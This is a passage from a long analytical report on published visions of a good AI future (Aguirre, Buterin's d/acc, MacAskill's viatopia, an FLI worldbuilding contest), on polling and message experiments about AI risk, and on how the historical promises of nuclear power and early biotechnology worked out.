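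| *d/acc* | Strong defences and no dominant central power | Air filters, open-source vaccines, secure software | Legal liability and, if necessary, a temporary cut in computing power | Buterin, on his own site |
| *Viatopia* | A society able to find its way to an excellent future | Abundance, knowledge, better ways to deliberate and cooperate | Nothing specific | Forethought |

The contest's rules, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, required each team to imagine a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years without a major war or other global catastrophe. Each team submitted a timeline with two events and one statistic for every year from 2022, two stories about a day in someone's life, answers to set questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The institute received entries from 144 teams in 44 countries. It puts the prize money at up to $100,000,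 while *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) puts it at $140,000.

These rules assumed that the hardest part was solved, much as Amodei's first essay assumed that alignment would work. They also ruled out any good future without AGI. The following year, the institute's head began arguing for a future without AGI, at least for now.

Aguirre would ban only AI that acts on its own, handles many kinds of task, and is highly capable, all at once. He would allow DeepMind's AlphaGo because it was brilliant at only one thing, playing Go. Under his plan, governments would cap the computing power behind AI systems, using security features built into the chips, and restrict the public release of powerful models. He also wants an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, which would include software with a mathematical proof that a person can switch it off.

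He answers Amodei's "country of geniuses" by saying that the world already has "millions of humans whose genius AI can help bring out". He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he argues that humanity could still build superintelligence later, once it was safe, and that "almost everyone" would share the rewards. The exceptions would include people who died during the wait. At the current death rate, about 620 million people would die in ten years, and faster AI might have prevented some of those deaths.

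Aguirre thinks people could probably manage tool AI as long as it stayed about as powerful as the best systems when he wrote, but AI has since become more powerful. Labs now sell models that can finish a day's software work on their own, so a government that adopted his plan today might have to withdraw existing products as well as stop new ones.

Buterin's essay imagines a pandemic in 2042. A day after scientists identify the virus, pocket testers can detect it in a single breath, and instructions for making a vaccine are due within weeks. Filters already clean most indoor air. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the outbreak ends in two months. D/acc stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones without giving more power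 to a central authority.

Buterin found one criticism of his earlier essay most compelling. AI safety researchers objected that its approach would be fine if superintelligence were fifty years away, but that with only a few years left, people also had to slow the dangerous work down. He proposes legal liability for users of AI first, and also for the companies that build or offer it. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would cover all the chips or none, which would make it hard for an army to exempt itself. But any one of the three bodies could then halt most of the world's AI, so the plan would centralize a lot of power even though it is meant to avoid that. Buterin calls both proposals stopgaps,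 since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

Entrepreneur First, which helps people found technology companies, launched a programme inspired by his first essay on the subject, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that interviewed him.

MacAskill doesn't describe a final destination. "Viatopia" is his word for a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His case for working on this, and not only on preventing extinction, uses a simple formula from Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*:

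value of the future = chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that surviving would lead to a future 10% as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future after survival as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

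The result depends heavily on the inputs. If a future in which humanity survives were half as good as the best possible one, the ratio would fall from 36 to 4. If humanity had only a 10% chance of surviving, and the value estimate stayed at 10%, the two gains would be equal. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely. He is also unsure how much anyone can do to improve the distant future, so working on the larger problem might still achieve less.

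None of these projects came from a lab, but the people and organizations behind them overlap. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth more than $600 million. The institute lists AI Pathways among its own projects, a pair of scenarios about tool AI and d/acc from another nonprofit, the Foresight Institute. Aguirre and Buterin both contributed to the scenarios. Buterin also has a commercial interest, since he made his fortune in cryptocurrency and his essay gives crypto communities a large role as early users of defensive technology.

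### Objections to writing utopias

MacAskill himself raises the oldest objection, that a detailed utopia imposes one group's values on everyone else. He points out that the perfect societies philosophers have proposed since Plato often look dystopian to later readers. A detailed picture can also hide disagreement among its authors. "Core Central", a second-prize entry in the contest, was written by seven academics who had to agree on a single world and built it around one central AGI system.

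The Future of Life Institute responded by publishing many imagined worlds without endorsing any of them. Its podcast series *Imagine A World* asked listeners whether they would want to live in each one. MacAskill instead describes the conditions for choosing well and leaves the choice open. But his conditions aren't neutral either, because he wants people to reflect on their values and better arguments to win over time. Someone who thinks a sacred text has settled what a good life is might reject that. He also criticises piecemeal problem-solving for not showing whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but his own list includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, and doesn't settle the question.

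Another worry is that hope makes people complacent. One contest entrant told the Future of Life Institute in an interview that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive as fast as it did in the entrant's story and for people still to handle it well enough to survive. Someone who read only the story could come away far too relaxed. A vision that lists the work still to be done, as Aguirre's does, is less likely to have this effect because it makes the good outcome depend on that work.

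The objection most relevant to company strategy is that labs can use outsiders' visions for their own purposes. One reader replied to MacAskill that the people in charge of AI were surely already working for "flourishing", a belief that labs would like everyone to hold. Buterin writes that any delay to technology and growth has costs "that are hard to overstate", and an advocate of speed could quote that sentence without his pages on liability and pauses. Contributors to the Foresight scenarios included people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the distinction between insiders and outsiders isn't always clear.

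Aguirre's vision is the hardest for a lab to adopt, because the lab would have to give up building superintelligence. The contest entries were much easier for labs to borrow from, because they all treated AGI as part of a good future. The contest's organiser, Anna Yelizarova, said the aim was only to show futures that weren't dystopian, "so people have something to work toward".

### What message experiments found

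In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick convenient results afterwards.

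Hoes and Gilardi showed participants in three groups five headlines each, with short summaries. One group read about AI catastrophe, another about present harms and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

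The table gives the effects of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
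| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Only one rating of present harms fell, in the second study, and the third study didn't replicate that drop. This is evidence against the complaint, which implies that those ratings should have fallen.

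The experiments provide less evidence about the effects of hope. Participants already thought AI was more capable of producing benefits than existential harm, and that the benefits were more likely. But the article's main text gives no estimate of the hopeful headlines' effect, so it doesn't show whether good news makes people complacent.

Later tests have also concentrated on warnings. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because people chose from broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Newcomers' estimates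 moved most, and none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

This is weak evidence of persuasion because the audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a better design, giving AI experts one of four texts at random, but none of the texts was a positive vision. Three were warnings or arguments about risk, and one was an ordinary news article.

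Even a well-run survey experiment measures people's opinions minutes after they read something researchers paid them to read. It can't show whether the effect lasts a month, whether people would have chosen to read the text, or what happens when they also hear the opposite from friends and politicians. Reading five headlines without a famous author is also very different from reading 14,700 words by the head of Anthropic. The most important readers of a vision may be officials and investors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how such narratives affect funding and regulators' attention.

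### Public opinion while the visions were appearing

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked Americans almost the same question since 2021. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the results as percentages of adults:

| Feeling about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern outweighs excitement | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
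| Excitement outweighs concern | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Both equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |

Public opinion of AI worsened sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared and before Andreessen published his manifesto. The figures hardly moved afterwards, when Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg published most of their visions. The visions didn't win the public over, though opinion might have become even worse without them.

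Few people read the published visions themselves. The nearly 600,000 readers of "The Gentle Singularity" would be about 0.2% of American adults, even if all of them were American. Pew's surveys have a margin of error of around two percentage points, so they couldn't detect the effect of one essay unless news coverage or advertising spread its message to many more people.

Poll wording changes the size of the negative majority but doesn't eliminate it. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five polls of randomly selected people. When Quinnipiac University offered a choice between more harm and more good, 55% chose harm and 34% chose good, a much narrower gap than Pew's. In October 2026, after Zuckerberg's summer campaign, Ipsos found that 17% thought AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% thought it was "extremely good". In a September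 Quinnipiac poll, 73% were also somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the American public. Pew's McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts may know more, but many of them also earn their living from AI.

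*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that practitioners were also less dismissive of AI's abilities. Its survey was small, mostly European and open to anyone. Of the 76 AI practitioners, 32% strongly believed that AI could not be creative, compared with 74% of the 212 members of the public. Practitioners were also more supportive of one of the labs' main requests to governments. Among them, 31% would let companies train models on copyrighted work without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public.

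Medical progress is the most common promise in these visions, but *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were split on whether AI would make patients' health better or worse. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with its use for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Young adults had become more pessimistic since 2022. But these questions were about AI in hospitals and doctors' surgeries, and a person could dislike an AI doctor and still expect AI to help discover a cure for cancer.

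Using AI hasn't made people much fonder of it either. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Mitchell, 2026, *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society*).

More promises of AI's benefits may not reassure people who already expect those benefits. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported both high expectations and growing concern in the same September poll. An essay about curing cancer could fully convince these readers and still not ease their worries about jobs or human survival.

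## What happened to the promises of nuclear power?

Nuclear power became one of the safest ways to make electricity, but it never became as cheap or as common as its American promoters forecast. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, expected nuclear plants to supply half the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied only a fifth. The promise also led Congress to make one agency responsible for both promoting and policing the industry, and to limit what companies would owe after a disaster.

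### Atoms for Peace

Americans first heard of atomic energy as a weapon, but hopeful predictions soon followed. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, cites a *Newsweek* forecast of atomic cars and tiny generators wired to clothing to keep people cool in summer. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee in December 1945 that atomic power "can cure as well as kill".

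In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the United Nations on December 8, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that governments give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency. The agency would use it for farming, medicine and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world". He said that peaceful atomic power was "no dream of the future" and that the capability "is here today", although no country had a nuclear power station yet.

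The speech was mainly diplomacy. Eisenhower wanted to slow the arms race, partly to free money for programmes at home, according to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*. His advisers' drafts focused on destruction, and he asked for something more hopeful. He also admitted privately that the plan would favour the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Mazuzan and Walker judge that the speech was partly propaganda and partly sincere. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it became much more important as an inspector than as a bank for nuclear fuel.

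America didn't expect to need nuclear electricity for at least a generation. Officials worried more about prestige. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned in October 1953 that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the "nuclear power race".

### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, made the most famous promise in a speech to science writers in New York on September 16, 1954. He said it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter", know famine only from history, and live far longer. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss* gives the *New York Times* headline as "Abundant Power From Atom Seen".

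In 1980 the nuclear industry's trade association argued that Strauss's phrase referred to fusion, which joins light atoms, not fission, which splits heavy ones and is used in every nuclear power station. Fusion research was still secret in 1954, so he couldn't have named it. Thomas Wellock, a government historian, rejects this explanation in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing about fusion in Strauss's papers on the speech, and his staff's suggestions for it had all concerned current business such as fission reactors. A few days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss on the radio about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, and he repeated the prediction and said the day might be "close at hand". When he did discuss fusion in public, in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

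Wellock has the better evidence, but he also shows that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss told the science writers that a serious government body shouldn't make predictions, and then made some "as a person". Power companies thought he was wrong. The president of one called the phrase "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, someone would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The commission's duller forecasts did more harm than Strauss's phrase, because utilities and governments based their plans on them.

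### One agency with two jobs

Under a 1946 law, only the government could own reactors. Eisenhower asked Congress to let private companies own them too, and on August 30, 1954, he signed a new Atomic Energy Act. It directed the Atomic Energy Commission, which still made nuclear weapons, to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy and to protect public health and safety. Mazuzan and Walker found that Congress had barely discussed the safety requirement.

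The two jobs conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. The commission's panel of safety experts doubted that anyone knew enough to call the reactor safe on that site. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and withheld the panel's report. Weinberg recalled in *Nuclear Energy* (1979) that a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant in 1966 and part of the fuel melted, though the containment held.

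After the permit, Senator Clinton Anderson asked whether a separate agency should regulate the industry. Strauss replied that the new industry needed "singleness of administration". His staff argued that a separate regulator would struggle to recruit good engineers and would lose daily contact with the government's laboratories. The argument was reasonable in 1957, when most people who understood reactors worked for the commission or its contractors. A congressional study found it valid for the time being but predicted that it would weaken once commercial nuclear power arrived. Congress left regulation with the commission for another 17 years.

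### Insuring against a disaster

Private companies were eager to build reactors but grew hesitant when they asked about insurance. General Electric warned Congress in 1954 that the damage from one accident could exceed the assets of the company and its insurer. Representative Chet Holifield complained that firms were now "putting their big toe in the water" after campaigning to enter the business.

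Insurers formed pools that could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant, four times the most they had ever offered another industry. Anderson proposed that the government add up to $500 million, a figure his committee's staff director had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The commission wanted no limit, because nobody could calculate how bad an accident might be.

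The commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to try. The laboratory's March 1957 report, usually called WASH-740, analyzed a hypothetical reactor of 100 to 200 megawatts about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of the reactor's radioactive fission products escaped. Depending mostly on the weather, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage.

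The experts the laboratory consulted put the yearly chance of such a release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor. The report admitted that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Even the most pessimistic estimate implied average damage of only $70,000 a year per reactor. The insurers were already planning to charge one plant $130,000 a year for their much smaller cover. A company could therefore afford the average loss, but a single accident might bankrupt it.

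Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, and Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1957. Private and government coverage totaled $560 million, 8% of the damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Companies owed nothing above that, so victims would have to share the $560 million and hope that Congress voted more. General Electric had said it would stop work on a large plant near Chicago if the bill failed. In terms of the promise-requirement cycle, Congress had accepted the promise of nuclear power and now had to remove the obstacles to it.

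Holifield was the only member of the committee to oppose the bill, calling it a subsidy that gambled with human lives. But in return for the limit, the public got Anderson's amendments, which required a safety panel to review every power reactor, publish its reports and give the public a hearing.

Brookhaven revised its study in 1965 for the much larger reactors that companies were planning. Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new worst case as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The commission kept the revision unpublished until 1973, which is some of the best evidence that promoting nuclear power interfered with its job of regulating it. The liability limit has cost taxpayers little so far. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, private insurers paid roughly $71 million, and the government has never had to compensate victims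 of an accident at a commercial plant. The original act was to cover ten years of new reactors, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

### Orders, forecasts and costs

Some members of Congress wanted the government to build the first large reactors itself. Senator Albert Gore called nuclear power "a race in which anything other than victory is a disastrous defeat". Strauss, who wanted private companies to set the pace, answered in June 1956 that "we are not engaged in a kilowatt race", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*.

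Utilities moved slowly until December 1963, when one in New Jersey ordered a reactor at Oyster Creek. General Electric had offered to build the whole plant for a fixed price that appeared to make it cheaper than coal. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants this way and lost close to $1 billion on them, but the low prices convinced other utilities that nuclear power had become competitive. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Many were to produce 800 megawatts or more, although no commercial American reactor then running produced even 300. Orders peaked at 41 in 1973. Utilities later cancelled about half of all the reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978.

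Forecasts rose with reactor orders. In the early 1970s the commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, and the International Atomic Energy Agency made a similarly bold forecast for the world. Weinberg, who had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory for many years, was more cautious. In 1979 he wrote of 200 American reactors by the 1990s, and a few years later he cited a worldwide estimate in *The Second Nuclear Era*.

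| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962 | Half of US electricity in 2000 | 20% |
| Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s | About 1,000 US reactors in 2000 | 104 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, 1974 | 3,600 to 5,000 gigawatts worldwide in 2000 | About 350 |
| Weinberg, 1979 | 200 US reactors by the 1990s | About 110 at the peak |
| Weinberg, early 1980s | 8% of the world's primary energy in 1990 | About 6% |

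Much of the error came from overestimating demand for electricity. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, a rate that would have multiplied it sixfold between 1973 and 2000. Growth slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, and use only doubled. This accounts for a factor of three in a forecast that was ten times too high.

Cost explains much of the rest. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office compared what utilities expected to pay for 75 reactors with what they actually paid. The figures below are adjusted for inflation and exclude interest, which grew as construction took longer.

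| Construction began | Reactors | Expected cost per kilowatt | Actual cost per kilowatt | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $612 | $1,279 | 109% |
| 1968–69 | 26 | $741 | $2,180 | 194% |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $829 | $2,889 | 248% |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $1,220 | $3,882 | 218% |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $1,263 | $4,817 | 281% |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $1,630 | $4,377 | 169% |

On average, a reactor cost about three times the estimate. Utilities raised their estimates with each new group of plants, but the real costs were still higher. New rules forced builders to redo finished work, especially after Three Mile Island, and supporters of nuclear power often blame regulation for the overruns. But the reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 already cost twice as much as expected, and the agency that approved them was also responsible for promoting them. Builders had also moved to much larger plants before learning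 from smaller ones, and they rarely built the same design twice.

An early choice of reactor may have made things harder. The commission based its first full-scale power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, on a submarine reactor because that design was the most advanced, and it went on to dominate the industry. Weinberg, who held a patent on an early version, wrote that its success on land was "still a source of wonder to its original designers".

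### Weinberg's Faustian bargain

Weinberg was one of the industry's strongest supporters, but he also described what its success would demand. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he said that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they asked for "both a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" that people weren't used to. Someone would have to guard reactors and their waste competently for longer than most governments last. The article began as a 1971 lecture, according to a translator's note to Weinberg (1996), *社会制度と原子力(その2)*, the Japanese version of a sequel he wrote two decades later.

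In 1979 he explained with some simple arithmetic why the price would rise as the industry grew:

years between serious accidents = 1 ÷ (yearly chance per reactor × number of reactors)

A government study led by Norman Rasmussen had put the chance of a meltdown with a significant release of radioactivity at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors, the world could expect one such accident every 200 years. With 10,000, enough to make nuclear power the world's main source of energy, it could expect one every two years. Weinberg thought the public would never accept that, even if few people were hurt, because television "converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere". To grow a hundredfold without causing accidents more often, the industry would have to make each reactor a hundred times safer.

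The record since then has been worse than Rasmussen's central estimate. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and four have melted down and released large amounts of radioactivity, one at Chernobyl in Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, which is still within the tenfold margin of error Rasmussen allowed. Four meltdowns are too few to establish a firm rate, especially since one tsunami caused three of them. Weinberg was right about the public reaction, at least in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to phase it out after Fukushima and closed its last reactors in 2023.

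Weinberg recalled in his memoirs that Holifield, who had once warned Congress about reactor safety himself, told him that if he was so worried about it, perhaps he should leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost his post as director of Oak Ridge in 1973. The next year Congress finally split the commission, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

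### What nuclear power delivered

By the early 1980s the world had almost 500 large reactors running, under construction or well along in planning. Weinberg called this a "fantastic success" but admitted that nuclear scientists were "very disappointed that we are not loved". In 1979 about 70 American plants made more than a tenth of the country's electricity, and nuclear power's share later doubled.

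Nuclear power is safer than the fear of accidents suggests. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution from coal kill about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, compared with 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. It assumes fewer than 500 deaths from Chernobyl, which is low, but the World Health Organization's estimate of up to 4,000 would raise it only to about 0.07. A country that burned coal because it feared reactors probably lost many more lives than it saved.

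France came closest to keeping the original promise. After the oil crisis, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge building programme in March 1974. The state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered long runs of nearly identical reactors, and nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from less than a tenth to about three quarters by 1990. The plan had envisaged 170 reactors by 2000, but France built 58. France also lost its skill at building reactors, and its next one, at Flamanville in Normandy, started supplying power in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times the original cost estimate.

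### How close is the comparison with AI?

Strauss promised longer lives and an understanding of ageing 70 years before Amodei did, and Murray's "nuclear power race" resembles today's arguments about China. General Electric's warning about insurance also resembles the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that insurers may be unable to cover the worst AI accidents. But the US government owned nuclear technology before private companies did, and it kept ownership of the fuel for another decade. Regulators therefore began with their own laboratories and experts, whereas AI labs employ many of the people who best understand their models. Nuclear power also spread slowly. The first American plant took more than three years to build, and a utility that lost confidence could cancel an order before the reactor ran. A lab can release a model to millions of people in a day, so a government has much less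 time to learn from early accidents or correct a bad forecast. Copying software is much cheaper than building a reactor, so cost overruns like those of the 1970s are more likely in AI's data centres and power stations than in the models.

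## What happened to the promises of biotechnology?

Some of biotechnology's promises came true within a few years, and others came true decades late. Diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria nine years after the first gene-splicing experiments. But 27 years passed between the first authorised gene-therapy trial and the first American approval of a gene therapy for an inherited disease. Unlike the promoters of nuclear power, biologists began by restricting their own research. Three years later, many were telling Congress about future medicines to avoid further restrictions.

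### A pause before the promises

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined DNA from different sources, making what scientists call recombinant DNA, and copied it inside bacteria. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, including Cohen and Boyer, asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of experiment in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other inserted DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The usual laboratory bacterium, E. coli, also lives in the human gut, so new genes might spread from it to other microbes.

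The letter is almost the opposite of a positive vision. Its signers mentioned the benefits in only half a sentence, admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and accepted that they might have to abandon worthwhile work. Researchers everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. But the pursuit of profit continued, and that November Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method.

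In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to resume. Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who had led the letter, made the final choice of guests. A few guests came from companies such as Merck and General Electric, and a handful of lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. Fredrickson (1991) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Philippe Kourilsky, a French participant, regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view". Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium, but the participants never formally discussed it. The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

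The Asilomar organisers tried to keep talk of benefits to a minimum. David Baltimore opened the meeting by telling participants that the hazards mattered more. The organisers' report, *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), conceded that the new methods had no practical application yet, but said there was "every reason to believe" that they would have some.

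On the last morning, the scientists voted to replace the moratorium with rules that required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria for riskier experiments. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and published full guidelines in 1976. Scientists had a strong reason to obey, because they could lose their grants for breaking the rules. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission in 1980, the NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's advisory committee, estimated in his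 foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that this caution set research back by two or three years at most.

### Medicines as an argument against regulation

Some scientists were already arguing that delaying research would do harm. Fredrickson records that at an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be "a small price" for controlling cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily include people who had nothing to do with the experiments.

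The NIH guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money, so in 1977 members of Congress introduced several bills to extend them. Under Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, a federal commission would have licensed and inspected laboratories. *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, opposed the bill and offered a short positive vision of corn and wheat that need no fertiliser, algae that make hydrogen from sunlight and water, and "Eventually, a cure for cancer".

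Insulin was a more immediate prospect. On May 23, William Rutter and Howard Goodman announced that their San Francisco laboratories had copied the rat insulin gene in bacteria. They didn't mention that a colleague had first done this with a carrier molecule the NIH hadn't yet certified, then repeated the work with an approved one. Critics doubted that patients needed bacterial insulin. In *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), a record of U.S. House hearings, some argued that pig insulin suited most patients and that companies could collect it more efficiently from slaughterhouses. They were largely right about how well it worked, as later trials found little difference between the two insulins. But they gave less weight to supply, which no longer depends on how many pigs people eat.

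On November 2, scientists told a Senate subcommittee that a California team had used bacteria to make somatostatin, a hormone found in the brain. Time's *Scientists use bacteria to make a human hormone* reported that the news strongly supported those who thought the benefits outweighed the dangers. The team had made about as much as other researchers once extracted from half a million sheep brains. Boyer led part of the work, and Genentech, the company he had co-founded the year before, helped pay for it. The team's paper didn't appear until December, so senators heard about the result before most biologists could examine the evidence.

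The lobbying was effective, but it came too late to explain the failure of Kennedy's bill. Kennedy had withdrawn his support in late September, citing new evidence about safety. Cohen had circulated experiments suggesting that bacteria could join DNA from different species without a scientist's help. In June, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, had concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of E. coli was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. The same month, 137 scientists at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting where the alarm had started in 1973, signed a letter against strict legislation. According to Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, several of the people who had first raised the alarm were now lobbying against the toughest provisions because they thought the work was safe.

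In *Molecular Politics*, the historian Susan Wright rejects the simple explanation that the rules changed because the facts changed. She emphasises how much uncertainty remained and how scientists and companies competed to control the technology. The record partly supports her. The Falmouth specialists had mainly considered one strain of one bacterium. The NIH's own experiment tested whether bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA could infect mice. Its reassuring results weren't published until 1979, when Congress had already lost interest.

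Harvard had its own interest in a federal law that would override local rules, because the city of Cambridge had halted some of its research in 1976. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that the university withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened the override, and that a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. A House committee approved a revised bill in 1978, but the full House never voted on it.

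The promised medicines probably weakened the case for strict rules, and the somatostatin result may have helped defeat the House bill. New evidence about safety explains more of Kennedy's retreat than the promises do. Nobody can separate the two influences completely, because many scientists made both arguments at once, and politicians who had heard that the danger was small had less reason to accept any delay to insulin.

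### A company with no product on sale

Genentech went public on October 14, 1980. It had made human insulin in bacteria two years earlier but had no products on the market, and most of its income came from research contracts with larger companies. It offered a million shares at $35. The price reached $88 within about an hour and closed at around $71, roughly double the offering price.

Much of the excitement that year was about interferon, a protein that helps the body fight viruses. *Time* had put it on the cover in March as a possible cancer drug. Several companies learned to make it in bacteria, but US regulators first approved it, in 1986, only for hairy-cell leukaemia, a rare disease.

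The bet on Genentech paid off. In October 1982, Eli Lilly won approval to sell the insulin it had licensed from Genentech, which later developed some of the most important cancer drugs of the 1990s. Investors in the wider industry also did reasonably well. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2007) cites a calculation that someone who bought into all 340 biotechnology share offerings from 1979 to 2000, and held the shares until January 2001, would have earned an average of 15% a year, compared with 14.8% for the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares. The end date makes biotechnology's returns look better, because it came less than a year after a boom in genome companies.

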